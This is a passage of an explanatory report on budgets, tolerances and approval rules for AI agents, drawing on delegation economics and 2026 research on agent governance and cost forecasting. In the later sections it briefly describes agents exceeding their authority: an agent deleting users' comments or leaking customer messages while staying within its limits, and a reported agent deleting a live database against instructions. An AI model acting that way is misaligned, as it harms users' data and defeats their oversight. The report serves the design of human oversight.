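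The same model shows when an agent should stop trying to solve a problem alone. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the agent's records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success. After two failures, the next search has only a 10% chance, because the answer probably isn't there. An agent looking for a cheaper way to finish the website might give up after a few attempts and ask.

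### Capped discretion and costly verification

The break-even rule assumes that the agent's forecast can be trusted. Economists who study delegation usually assume that the agent, whether a person or an organization, knows how much the work needs but wants to spend more than that.

In the late 1970s, Bengt Holmström analyzed how an approver should set limits when it can't use payments to make the agent honest. The approver chooses a range of permitted amounts, and the agent picks one. If the agent leans toward spending too much, then under fairly mild conditions the best range is every amount up to a cap. The agent can then use what it knows about the work, while the cap prevents the largest excesses.

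In 1979, Robert Townsend added the option of finding out the truth at a cost. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes his contracts as ones in which the approver checks some cases and takes the right action for each, but treats all unchecked cases the same. For example, a lender can accept a fixed repayment without looking at the borrower's books, and inspect them only if the borrower can't pay.

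Halac and Yared (2020) combined the two ideas in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*. They proved that if verification is cheap enough, the best rule is a "threshold with an escape clause". The agent may spend any amount up to a threshold without review. If it needs substantially more, it can request a review and then receives the amount the work needs. This closely resembles a tolerance with an exception procedure.

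The proof rests on several assumptions, which Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, an earlier version, explain in detail:

- The agent knows exactly how much the work needs, while the approver knows only how likely each level of need is.
- The agent wants to spend more than the work needs, though not necessarily as much as possible.
- A review has a fixed cost and always reveals the true need.
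- The approver can't pay or fine the agent, but can commit to a rule in advance, including a penalty for requesting a review without qualifying for one.

The review gives agents with large needs the right amount and stops agents with small needs from pretending to have large ones. Reviewing everyone is never best, however cheap reviews are, because the approver can save money by giving agents with the smallest needs a small fixed amount without a review.

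### A worked example

Suppose a job may need anywhere from $0 to $100 beyond its baseline, with every amount equally likely. The agent always wants $20 more than the job needs. The user's loss is the square of the difference between what the agent spends and what the job needs, measured in hundreds of dollars. A $10 error therefore causes a loss of 0.01, and a $20 error causes a loss of 0.04. A review causes a loss of 0.01, the same as a $10 error.

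| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.0400 |
| Cap of $80, no review | 0.0293 |
| Review every job | 0.0100 |
| Allowance of $10, with more on review only if the need exceeds $20 | 0.0087 |

Under the $80 cap, the agent overspends by $20 whenever the job needs less than $60. This happens 60% of the time and adds 0.0240 to the average loss. The other jobs all get $80, which is within $20 of what they need, and they add 0.0053. Without reviews, no other cap gives a lower average loss.

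Under the last rule, jobs that need less than $20 get $10 without review. These are 20% of jobs, and they add only 0.0007. The other 80% go to review, which adds 0.0080. A job that needs $15 gets only $10 because a $5 shortfall does less harm than a review. These are the best figures for a rule of this form.

The agent with the $15 job would still want a review, because it would then receive $15. The rule works only if the user refuses such requests, even when they are justified. If the user kept the $10 allowance but granted every justified request, agents would ask whenever they needed more than $10. Reviews would then cover 90% of jobs, and the average loss would be 0.0093.

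Halac and Yared suggest that an approver who can't stick to such refusals may want to make reviews burdensome for the agent. Writing an exception report is already a burden for a project manager. An AI agent can write one in seconds, and the user pays for it, so the agent's software might need to block small requests instead.

Reviewing 80% of jobs is hardly management by exception. The rate is so high in this example because large needs are common and the agent's overspending is expensive compared with a review. If the agent wanted only $5 more than the job needed, a $95 cap with no reviews would lose just 0.0023. An agent that rarely overspends should therefore get much more freedom.

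### When the escape clause is not the best rule

If a review in the example cost 0.04 instead of 0.01, the best escape clause would result in a loss of 0.0293, no better than the $80 cap alone. At some intermediate costs, reviews can be worthwhile even though the escape clause is not the best way to use them. Halac and Yared give examples, also with evenly spread needs and squared errors, in which the approver does better by reviewing only medium-sized requests.

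A rule might require review of a $50 request but not a $90 one. The review stops agents with small needs from claiming $50. They have no reason to claim $90 instead, because they don't want to spend that much. The approver therefore doesn't have to review the largest requests.

But an agent that needs only $50 might now say it needs $90 to avoid the review. To prevent this, the approver has to promise it more than $50 and keep the promise even after the review shows that $50 is enough. Halac and Yared proved that if the approver can't commit to wasteful decisions like this, the escape clause is again the best rule whenever reviews are worth having. Their exception therefore seems unlikely to matter much for ordinary users, who will probably approve only what the review shows is needed.

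International trade offers some evidence that real limits follow this pattern. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments can set tariffs freely up to an agreed cap. They can exceed it if an investigation shows that imports have injured a domestic industry. Beshkar and Bond's model predicts lower caps where investigations are cheaper, or where a government's preferred tariff is further above the level best for all countries.

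The second prediction fits their data. Countries with more power to move world prices, and so more to gain from high tariffs, had lower caps and used the escape procedure more often. Exceptions were still rare, with governments opening safeguard cases on 0.39% of about 416,000 combinations of country and product. The pattern is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that negotiators chose the caps for these reasons.

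### Reviews at a fixed time

An approver can also schedule a review in advance, as happens at the end of a stage in PRINCE2. *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review* (Liu, 2026) models a project with two rounds of funding and a review between them. The agent knows the project's quality and always wants more money. The review result is either good or bad, and better projects are more likely to get a good one, but the result can be wrong.

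In the best plan, an agent that claims a higher-quality project receives more money at first but less after a bad review. This makes exaggeration risky, because a weak project is more likely to fail the review. The approver's expected results are better in the first round than in the second, because the prospect of a review makes the first claims more informative.

The same approach could discourage inflated baselines. If a provider's software proposes a generous budget for a job, the user could approve it on the condition that poor progress at the halfway point leads to a larger cut. This would work only if the user set the terms before the job began and kept to them.

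### Ordinary variation and false alarms

A limit can also be too tight for the ordinary variation in costs. Factories deal with a similar problem using control charts, which Walter Shewhart developed in the 1920s. An engineer plots measurements from a process and draws limits around the average, usually three standard deviations above and below it. The engineer looks for a cause only when a measurement falls outside the limits. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, a process with nothing wrong produces a false alarm about once in 370 measurements. With limits at two standard deviations, the rate is about once in 22.

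Costs tend to be lopsided, because a job can cost three times its estimate but can't cost less than nothing. A lognormal distribution has this shape, and its spread depends on sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm of cost. If sigma is 0.5 and the baseline is the median cost, about two thirds of normal runs cost between 61% and 165% of the baseline, and about a third breach a 25% tolerance. To reduce these false alarms to 5% of normal runs, the user would need a tolerance of about 128%.

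Setting the baseline at the average cost instead of the median reduces breaches, because a few very expensive runs pull the average up. Only about a quarter of normal runs then breach the 25% tolerance. More consistent costs reduce breaches much more, to about 1% of normal runs with a sigma of 0.1. Bai and colleagues found a twofold spread between repeated runs, which corresponds to a sigma of roughly a third, before counting any error in the baseline.

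A wider tolerance reduces false alarms but misses more real problems. Suppose 50 runs in every 1,000 have gone wrong, perhaps because the agent is repeating a failed step, and these typically cost twice the baseline. With a sigma of 0.5 for both kinds of run, the results are:

| Tolerance | False alarms from 950 normal runs | Problems caught out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 311 | 41 |
| 50% | 198 | 36 |
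| 100% | 79 | 25 |
| 150% | 32 | 16 |

At a 25% tolerance, fewer than one in eight exceptions involves a real problem. At 150%, a third do, but the user misses most of the runs that went wrong. No tolerance on total cost separates the runs that went wrong from the others well, so the software should also look for more direct signs of trouble, such as repeated errors.

Accounting models of variance investigation address this trade-off by including the value of finding a problem. An investigation is worthwhile if the probability of a problem, multiplied by the saving from catching it, exceeds the cost of investigating. If catching a bad run saves $10 and asking the user costs $1, asking is worthwhile once the chance of a problem exceeds 10%, which in this example happens when the forecast is about 85% over the baseline.

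The earlier rule gave a break-even point of 32% for the same $1 interruption, partly because it addressed a different risk, that the user may refuse to continue a run that is working but has become too expensive. An exception that counts as a false alarm on a control chart may therefore still be worth raising with the person paying. The agent should make clear in its request whether it suspects a fault or the job is just costing more than expected.

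More frequent checks create more false alarms. If an agent makes ten independent forecasts during a run, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 40% chance of at least one. Successive forecasts of the same run are not independent, so the real figure would be lower. To reduce false alarms, the software could wait for two forecasts in a row to breach the tolerance, though this would delay some useful warnings.

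### When the approver doesn't know the likely need

Halac and Yared assume the approver knows how likely each level of need is. A user who gives an agent a new kind of work doesn't know this. Two papers from 2026 drop the assumption and look for the rule with the best worst-case result. Neither includes reviews that reveal the true need, so they are more about how to set a cap than when to ask for approval.

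In Jia (2026), *Random Cap*, the approver knows the average need but not how needs vary around it. Any fixed cap performs badly for some pattern of needs. The approver can get a better guarantee by drawing the cap at random and then telling the agent what it is.

For example, suppose the amount the agent wants ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, and the agent always wants 0.2 more than the approver would choose. The best fixed cap guarantees an average loss of at most 0.0400, and the best random cap reduces this to 0.0367. The random cap is 0.8 half the time, 0.3 about 4% of the time, and between the two otherwise. If the approver knows the full distribution of needs, a random cap is no better than the best fixed cap.

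He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, assume that the approver knows only the range, not even the average. The best fixed rule is then either to allow any amount or to allow only one. The best random rule always allows a low default amount and never allows amounts just above it. It may also allow larger amounts between randomly drawn lower and upper limits.

The benefit depends on how much the agent tends to overspend. If needs range from 0 to 1 and the agent wants 0.5 more than necessary, the random rule cuts the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.17. If it wants only 0.2 more, the loss falls from 0.0400 to 0.0393. Few users would accept a random budget for their agent in return for such a small improvement.

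The gap above the default may be more useful than the lottery because it makes the agent choose between managing on the default and seeking substantially more. He and colleagues also describe a two-stage version. The approver first announces the smallest amount available above the default, and the agent decides whether to apply. A lottery then determines whether the agent can choose a larger amount or must accept the default. An ordinary approval process could keep the first stage and replace the lottery with a review. As the user collects records of similar jobs, likely needs become clearer and there is less reason to plan for the worst case.

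### Inattentive reviewers and mistaken agents

The models usually assume that a review produces the right answer. Halac and Yared expect their main results to hold if reviews are accurate enough, but a very inaccurate review adds expense with little benefit. In the worked example, suppose the user sometimes approves whatever the agent requests, including the unnecessary $20. If this happens in about 65% of reviews, the escape clause is no better than the $80 cap. The real result could be worse, because agents with small needs would also start requesting reviews.

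If an inattentive user notices only half of the overruns they would refuse after careful thought, the break-even point for a $1 interruption rises from 32% to 45%. Such a user should therefore get fewer questions, about larger overruns. Experiments are needed to measure how often people miss overruns they would have refused, and to test whether fewer questions would improve their attention.

Most of these models also limit only one quantity. A project with several tolerances has more ways to trigger an exception. If 10% of normal runs breach each tolerance, and the breaches are independent, 27% of normal runs will breach at least one of three tolerances and 52% at least one of seven, the number in PRINCE2. The user could compensate by widening each tolerance, but would then catch fewer real problems with cost or scope.

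Choosing between several plans is harder still. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025) studied an approver who must choose one of several options and can pay to inspect each. The agent knows what every option is worth but may lie. Finding the best rule is NP-hard, so no known fast method works in every case. If consulting the agent is free, the better of two simple rules gives the approver at least a third of the best possible value. The approver either inspects only the option the agent proposes or chooses without the agent's help.

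Delegation theory also assumes that the agent knows what the work needs, which an AI agent may not. An agent that expects to need $5 more, but will need $40, has no reason to request a review. A limit on actual spending will eventually stop it, but only after the money is spent. A separate forecast based on similar past runs might reveal the problem sooner.

The user may also know things that the agent doesn't. Halac and Yared's model would give complete freedom to an agent that understood the job perfectly and had no tendency to overspend, but it assumes that the user has no private information. A user who has decided to close the website next month might refuse even $5 that the agent needs to finish the move.

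## Proposed tolerance rules for AI agents

A theory of when an agent should ask for approval helps its user only if it is built into the software that runs the agent. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such software, describes three points at which a person usually decides: before each consequential action, after the agent has acted, or when the software detects a sign of risk, such as low confidence. A tolerance makes departure from the approved plan one of those signs. Researchers proposed several such rules in 2026, although some of the rules stop the work without asking anyone.

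### Budgets that end the run

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe a research system that ran up a $47,000 bill in late 2025 because two of its four agents got stuck asking each other for clarification and nobody noticed for eleven days. They propose a contract with seven parts: the inputs, the required output, the skills and tools the agent may use, a budget for each resource, a time limit, the criteria for success and the conditions that end the work. The budgets might be 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5. The run ends when any one of them runs out.

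Ye and Tan propose a hard cap on several quantities at once, and leave rules about when a person must approve something to future work. They suggest a warning when the agent has used 80% of whichever budget is closest to running out, which a developer could turn into a request for approval. But like the 75% notice on federal contracts, it would also go off in runs that are going well.

In one of the paper's four experiments, agents attempted 70 programming problems with and without a contract. The contract reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, which could be chance in a sample this small. The contract set a budget of 50,000 tokens, but it also halved the maximum number of rounds and showed the agents how much they had left. The experiment can't separate these effects, so the 90% saving is weak evidence that the token budget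 itself reduces use.

In another experiment, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it. Like Docker's cap, this limit is checked only between calls to the model, because providers report the total when each call ends. A user who can't spend more than $25 should set the cap below $25 by the cost of the largest likely call.

### A price above a payment mandate

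Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) governs purchases an agent makes for a user. The user can either approve the final checkout directly or sign an "open mandate" in advance, which sets constraints such as a price range and a list of sellers. With an open mandate, the agent later creates a "closed mandate" for one purchase at an exact price.

If the open mandate allows up to $5 for the first month of web hosting and the price is $6, the mandate doesn't authorize the purchase. The agent can look for a cheaper host, or the user can presumably sign a new mandate or approve the $6 checkout directly. The mandate has no tolerance above the $5 limit, so a user who would accept $6 has to say so at the start.

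The limit blocks the payment, but the agent may keep using tokens as it searches for a better price. The payment processor sends the agent a signed receipt showing whether it accepted or rejected the mandate, so the user would depend on the agent to report a rejection.

A mandate can also set a total budget for repeated purchases. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate* page, checking a payment against this budget requires a record of earlier payments under the same mandate. *ActWithin* (2026), a paper on batches of agent payments, adds that AP2 restricts overlapping mandates until the agent has a receipt showing an error. Without that restriction, an agent that thought a payment had failed might pay twice.

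### Rules that refer the decision to a person

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) proposes that an agent refer a decision to a person if any one of three conditions holds: its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds an autonomous spending limit.

The confidence threshold can come from the same kind of break-even calculation as a cost tolerance. If a question costs $1 and a mistake costs $10, an agent should ask when it is less than 90% confident, under the formula in *Act or Escalate?* (2026). The spending limit is cruder because it isn't tied to an approved plan, so a limit that suits a $20 job will interrupt a $200 job long before anything has gone wrong.

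Roitman reports no test of the rule. A later chapter of the book describes a gateway that ends any task over its budget and sends an error to the agent that assigned the task. A developer who used both would have to set the spending limit for asking the user below the limit for ending the task, or the task would end before the user was asked.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) works through a similar case. A company's purchasing agent tries to place an irreversible $45,000 order, which exceeds the company's $10,000 threshold. The software suspends the order and sends the supply chain manager a structured message, and the agent places the order only after the manager approves it. In another case, an agent about to contact a supplier that isn't on the approved list switches to one that is and continues without asking, which seems right when an acceptable alternative exists.

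*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) suggests splitting the approval into stages. The user first authorizes limited exploration. The agent then uses what it learns to look for a plan that fits the permissions it already has, and asks separately for anything more. For the website, the user might allow $1 for reading the old site's files and comparing hosts. A baseline set after this exploration should be more reliable than one set before it, so a later breach would be less likely to result from a bad estimate.

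Zhou and Zhang also want agents to reuse approvals. For example, an agent may need six tool calls to set up a new mailbox that the user has approved at a certain price. It can make all six without asking again as long as the conditions of the approval still hold, but it has to ask again if the price rises or the plan changes. Zhou and Zhang present both ideas as directions for research and have not tested them experimentally.

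### Distance from the plan

Scope, unlike money and time, has no ready-made unit. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* measures the distance between the old plan and its replacement by counting the actions that differ. If a ten-step plan for moving the website loses one step and gains another, the distance is 2. If the agent starts again, keeping four of the original steps and replacing the other six with six new ones, the distance is 12.

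The paper puts a price on each unit of distance from the old plan, because people may have approved that plan and other agents may be relying on it. Suppose a fresh plan would leave the user $3 better off than a patched one, before counting the disruption, but is 10 units farther from the old plan. The patched plan is the better choice if each unit costs more than 30 cents. If there is no penalty for change and new plans take almost no effort to write, the best policy is to replan after nearly every setback. Language models are making plans easier to write, so the paper recommends that developers give the agent an explicit penalty for changing them.

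How a plan's steps depend on each other affects how far a failure spreads. If each of ten steps depends on the one before, a random failure puts an average of 5.5 steps in doubt, including the failed one. With two independent chains of five steps, the average is 3. Moving the email accounts and the image library as independent chains should therefore require smaller revisions than moving them in sequence.

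In this model the agent itself chooses whether to repair the plan, when the damage is shallow, or replan, when it is deep. If neither is worthwhile, it abandons the goal, which can mean handing the problem to a person. Under a tolerance rule, the same measure would determine when the agent must ask for approval. With a limit of 4, the agent could replace two of the ten steps and would need approval for any larger revision. The count should start from the original plan, because otherwise five small repairs could replace half of it without approval. The Nunn-McCurdy Act keeps an original baseline for the same reason.

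The paper also considers a fixed penalty for getting any revision approved. This doesn't affect the choice between repairing and replanning, since it applies to both. But an agent that carries on with a damaged plan avoids the penalty, so a larger one makes carrying on more attractive. A developer who penalizes an agent for interrupting users may end up with one that persists with a bad plan.

Distance has weaknesses as a measure of scope. Swapping one file-copying tool for another scores 2, and so does replacing "keep the old site online" with "delete the old site". The score also depends on how detailed the plan is. If a plan says only "move the site" and "check it", the agent can change almost everything it does and still score 0.

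The results come from equations and computer checks of those equations, not from tests of working agents. The paper cites earlier experiments with travel-planning agents, in which repairs preserved 86–92% of an itinerary and full replanning preserved 57–65%. These experiments support the assumption that repairs stay closer to the original plan, but they don't show how much a change affects the person who approved that plan.

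### Taking over after errors

Errors can reveal trouble before it appears in the total cost. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, describe a programming agent that looked for a script in the wrong place, although an earlier search had found it. The agent then reported that a setup step was missing, even though it had already seen a file containing that step. In their model, each error raises the chance of more errors, an effect that fades over time. A supervisor decides how carefully to check the work, and how urgently to take over from the agent or hand control back.

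The trigger here is recent history, so a cluster of errors can justify a takeover even if the project currently looks fine. Yan and colleagues found, in records of programming agents and of agents on other tasks, that models that included past errors predicted later ones better than models that didn't. The programming test contained only 52 errors, and Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and their labels provisional.

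The takeover policy was tested only in simulation. It scored better than leaving the AI in charge throughout (−93.6 against −98.1) and, from a different starting point, better than leaving the human in charge throughout (−94.7 against −96.0). But the simulation assumes that human checking reduces errors, so these results can't show that a real takeover would help.

The policy is also sensitive to how strongly one error leads to another. When the AI started in control, tripling that strength raised the human's share of time in control from 0.9% to 73.6%. Few users could estimate this strength for their own agent. The policy would not work as an emergency stop either, because it sets the probability of a takeover at each moment, not the time it happens. A simpler version for the website would make a new forecast after any two errors within ten minutes, though nobody has tested that threshold.

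### Who stops and who asks

| Design | Trigger | Response | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Tan | Any budget or the time limit runs out | The run ends | Four experiments with agents |
| AP2 | The price or total is outside the mandate | The mandate doesn't cover the payment | Sample transactions |
| Roitman | Low confidence, an irreversible action or cost over a limit | A person decides | None reported |
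| *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* | Damage to the plan passes a threshold | The agent replans or abandons the goal, perhaps by asking a person | Calculations from the model |
| Yan and colleagues | Recent errors | A person becomes more likely to take over | Prediction from old records, control in simulation |
| Zhou and Zhang | The plan needs more permission than the user gave | The user decides | None, proposed for research |

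Proposals like these can show that a rule is precise enough to program, and Ye and Tan's experiments also show that software can enforce one. But none of the tests involved a user deciding whether to pay for an overrun, so they don't show whether people would answer well or want to be asked. None of the six rules compares a forecast of the final cost with a figure the user approved, so that comparison has to come from project management.

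### The website move as a full rule

The user keeps the baseline and tolerances already set for the website move and adds a second cost limit at 75% above the original baseline.

| | Original baseline | Limit at the start | Limit if the user approves $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20 | $25 | $35 |
| Time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Files changed outside the folder | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After 50 minutes the agent has spent $12 and done 40% of the work. At this rate the move will take 125 minutes, which is fine, but it will cost $30. The agent therefore asks for renewed approval at $12, when a refusal can still save the user $18.

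Since the forecast depends on that 40%, the software should calculate progress from things it can count, such as pages that load on the new host and mailboxes that receive a test message.

If the user approves $30, a 25% tolerance would let the agent spend up to $37.50. The second limit, 75% over the original $20, reduces that to $35. The second limit is the lower of the two whenever the new baseline is above $28. If the forecast later reached $36, the user could still agree, but would have to raise the second limit deliberately, with the original $20 shown on the screen. The percentages are a matter of judgment. The break-even example gave about 32% for a job of this size when a question costs $1, and no experiment supports 75% in particular.

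The cost limit is also a hard cap in case the forecast fails. If the agent has spent nearly $25 and nobody has approved more, the software stops it while the remaining budget can still cover one expensive call.

The agent must ask before changing a file outside the folder, however little the change costs. For example, it must ask before making a two-cent edit to a settings file that the user's other website shares. Approval covers that file for that purpose, so the agent can later correct its own typo there without asking again. The software has to check every attempt to change a file, including attempts made through typed commands. If it checked only the editing tool, the agent could use a command to change files outside the folder without approval.

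### What the request contains

A PRINCE2 exception report covers similar ground at greater length. For the website, the user needs to see:

- the approved cost of $20, the $12 spent so far and the forecast of $30, with the progress count behind it;
- the cause, and whether the agent suspects a fault or the job is simply bigger than expected;
- the current state of the work, including whether the old site is still online;
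- the options: finish for another $18, leave out the image library and finish for another $11, or stop and restore everything for $2;
- the new limit of $35 that comes with approving $30;
- the deadline for an answer, and what the agent will do without one.

The cheaper version would bring the total to $23, within the original tolerance, but it still needs the user's consent because it changes what they get. Zhou and Zhang likewise recommend that an approval request explain what extra access it would allow and whether a less intrusive alternative exists.

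The software should fill in the amounts from its own records. The agent has to write the explanation, but if it misunderstood the job, it may also misunderstand why it is late. The user can at least check the explanation against the progress count.

### While the agent waits

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes two ways to suspend an agent. A "pause" ends when a condition is met or a timer runs out. An "escalation" lasts until the approver responds, and the approver can do more than say yes or no, such as letting the work continue with fewer permissions. An exception should work like an escalation, because with a timed pause, the user's silence would count as consent.

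Timers are still useful inside the tolerance. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lets an agent send a short question with a set of answers and a default that applies if nobody replies in time. In its example, a customer with two orders mentions canceling one. The website agent might use such a question to ask whether to keep an old photo gallery, with "keep it" as the default. The default has to be something the user has already authorized, which doesn't include spending $30.

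When the exception occurs, the agent should finish any step that would leave the site broken if interrupted, save its work and stop calling the model. If the agent is renting a server at ten cents an hour, waiting adds $2.40 a day, which counts toward the total. If 24 hours pass without an answer, the agent should shut down the server, leave the old site online and keep the files it has copied, so the user can still say yes later.

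If the user refuses, the agent has to undo what it did. Tallam's design saves a state the agent can return to and pairs each action, where possible, with another that reverses it. Some actions can't be reversed. The agent could restore the old site's settings, but it couldn't recall an email telling customers about the new address, so it should leave such steps until last. Tallam tested the part of the software that makes these decisions, but not the whole system with working agents.

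### One budget for several subtasks

If the agent hands parts of the job to helpers, they all draw on the same $25. Ye and Tan require the budgets of subtasks to add up to no more than the parent's, and suggest holding back 10–15% for surprises. For the website, the main agent could allot $9 to the files, $6 to the email accounts and $5 to the image library. It would keep $2 for restoring the old site and $3, or 12%, in reserve.

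Unspent money returns to the reserve. If the email accounts cost only $4, the reserve grows to $5. If the image library then needs $8 instead of $5, the main agent can cover the extra $3 without asking, because the three subtasks will still total $21. If the files were also forecast to cost $14, the total would be $26 and the user would get a single request about the whole job.

Helpers working at the same time can still overspend if each checks the balance before the others have paid. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorizes buying one item, but two helpers each have permission to buy one, and the user ends up with two. The software has to check the balance and reserve the money in one step so the second helper can't spend the same money.

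A payment is harder to handle when its outcome is unclear. If a $5 payment for hosting times out, the host may or may not have received it, so the software should keep the $5 reserved until the host confirms either way. The software can also attach the same identifier to every attempt so that the host recognizes a repeat. But as Zhou and Zhang point out, an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. If it buys from another host instead, the first host can't detect the duplicate purchase.

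### Staying within every number

The main objection to these rules is that an agent can stay within every limit and still do something the user would reject. Suppose it moves the website for $14 in 80 minutes and never touches a file outside the folder. To get past an import error, it deletes eight years of readers' comments. It also connects the contact form to a free outside service, which then receives every customer's message.

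The usual response is to combine the numerical limits with standing rules about particular actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a suitable order, in which the software first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything on a safe list, and sends whatever remains to a person. For the website, deleting the old site or its backups would be forbidden. Reading and editing files in the folder would be allowed within the cost and time limits. Sending data to a new service is on neither list, so the agent would have to ask, even if the user had never thought of it.

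The software must enforce these rules itself, because an agent may not follow them. Yan and colleagues cite a case from July 2025 in which a programming agent from Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. Rules can also lose detail when they are passed to the software that enforces them. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. If the mail service receives only a general permission to send mail, it will also let the agent send the summary to Bob.

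Steps that are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination. Reading customers' messages and contacting an outside service may each be fine, but an agent that does both could leak the messages. Tallam proposes making permissions depend on what the agent has already done, so that an agent that reads confidential material cannot send data externally for the rest of the session.

Standing rules would not have saved the comments, because the agent deleted them while editing files it was allowed to edit. A check on the result, such as comparing the number of comments before and after, would have caught the loss. Ye and Tan's contracts include such checks, but each check has a weight, and the work counts as successful when the total weight of the passed checks reaches a threshold. If the comments carry 10% of the weight and the threshold is 80%, the agent can delete all of them and the work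 can still count as successful. The user should be able to mark some checks as essential.

This reply works for actions and results that somebody can describe in advance. It doesn't cover a layout the user finds ugly, or a rewritten welcome page that no longer sounds like them. More rules would catch a few more of these cases, but they would also move the user back toward approving every action. It is probably better to show the user the finished site while the old one is still online.

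## Tests of whether agents forecast costs and stay within limits

In the website example, the software asks the user for more money because it forecasts a final cost of $30. If such forecasts are too low, the user hears about overruns too late to save much, and if they are too high, the user has to answer needless questions. In 2026, several research groups compared agents' forecasts with what the work actually used. Others tested whether agents stay within a budget or do more than the user asked.

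### What agents predict before they start

Bai and colleagues asked eight models to estimate how many tokens they would need to fix each of 500 programming problems. The models could read the code and run existing tests before estimating, but they could not attempt a fix. No estimate could have been exact, because token use varies so much between repeated runs of the same task.

The best correlation between predicted and actual token use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions of how much it would write. Those predictions account for only about 15% of the variation between tasks. All eight models underestimated their token use. The underestimates were worst for the tokens they would read, which make up most of the cost, and the predictions stayed low even for tasks that used millions of tokens. Bai and colleagues do not report the average shortfall.

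The instructions included a worked example with an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have influenced the answers. Without the example, the two models that still followed the instructions underestimated by more, so the example had not caused the bias.

Estimating also costs money. Sonnet 4.5 spent about a third as much on its estimate as on the task itself. At that rate, an estimate for a $20 website move would cost more than $6, which exceeds the entire $5 tolerance. GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% of the task's cost on its estimate and predicted nearly as well.

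People are not much better at predicting token use. Professional developers had rated how long each problem would take a person, and 6.7% of the problems they rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. An agent's estimate may still help pick out unusually expensive jobs, as Bai and colleagues suggest. But a user who adopts it as the baseline will usually start too low, and ordinary runs will then breach the tolerance.

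### Asking the agent again during the work

An agent might forecast better once it has seen some of the work. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models, then showed each model its own run up to a given turn. The model had to give a range for the tokens still needed or say that it could not finish. The tests covered repairing software, searching for answers, solving a box-pushing puzzle and managing a simulated warehouse.

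In software repair, the ranges contained the true figure between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. Every model underestimated more often than it overestimated in all four settings. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and gave warnings only in the last fifth.

Although the warnings came late, stopping a run when the model declared it impossible saved 28–64% of the tokens on failed runs. It also reduced the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If the software had asked a user instead of stopping, some of those runs might still have succeeded.

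Training raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether tasks were feasible from 25.5% to about 90%, but its predicted ranges for the remaining cost contained the actual cost at most 47% of the time.

In the warehouse test, Lin and colleagues also compared the models' forecasts with a simple projection of spending so far. For money, the projection was often about as accurate as the models. This is encouraging for the website rule, which uses much the same arithmetic, but a warehouse that buys stock every two weeks probably spends more evenly than a programming agent.

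### Forecasting from outside the agent

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name that forecasts an agent's token use without asking the agent. The program learns from records of finished runs, which in the tests numbered 11,712 and covered 240 tasks and six models. After each call to the model, it updates its forecast from observable signs such as the tokens used so far, the items left on the agent's to-do list and the number of recent calls without progress. The updates for a coding run take about 33 milliseconds in total.

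The method accounts for an agent rereading its own record on each call. A stretch of work with n calls that starts with a record of L tokens uses nL + b tokens, where b covers everything except rereading that starting record. If the stretch adds g tokens to the record, each of the next m calls reads those too, which adds m × g tokens. Opening a large file early therefore uses more tokens than opening the same file near the end.

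In one run, an agent had to answer a question about a long document. It found its answer in the first call but failed to save it because a file with that name already existed. Fixing this and checking the result took five more calls, each of which reread the starting record of about 130,000 tokens. The run used 787,465 tokens, all but about 9,000 of them from reading that record six times. TokenCast had forecast 526,000 tokens at the start and raised this to 835,000 after the failed save.

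The table compares TokenCast with the agents' own forecasts. The errors are for GPT-5.4 on programming tasks, as a percentage of the average amount being forecast. The last two rows come from repeated runs on four kinds of task, and a perfectly calibrated method would score 90%.

| | TokenCast | Agent's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the total, before the run | 30% | 32% |
| Error in the remaining tokens, during the run | 28% | 44% |
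| 90% ranges that contained the truth, before the run | 82% | 53% |
| 90% ranges that contained the truth, during the run | 91% | 77% |

Before a run begins, TokenCast has almost no advantage over the agent's own forecast. Its ranges are better calibrated, but they average about 750,000 tokens wide, more than the 476,000 that a typical coding run used. An error of 30% on a $20 job is $6, so neither method could predict beforehand whether the job would stay within a $5 tolerance. TokenCast's advantage comes once it can observe part of the run, when its average error is about 80,000 tokens, or 17% of an average coding run.

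In one recorded run, TokenCast first forecast that a code repair would use 194,638 tokens. A 25% tolerance above that baseline would set the limit at about 243,298. The forecast rose to 281,746 after a test failed for an unrelated reason, then fell to 252,381 after the agent found a workaround. Both forecasts were above the limit, so the software would have raised an exception each time. The run finished at 243,371 tokens, only 73 over the limit, so the exceptions would have been correct but hardly worth the user's attention.

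Accuracy also depends on the kind of work. For GPT-5.4, forecasts made before the run had an error of 4% on questions about long documents and 64% on questions that required searching. When TokenCast had no records of a kind of work, its error in forecasting the remaining tokens was 47% larger than the agent's own. With records of ten similar tasks, its error was 9% smaller than the agent's, and with twenty, 15% smaller.

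### Stopping early on a forecast

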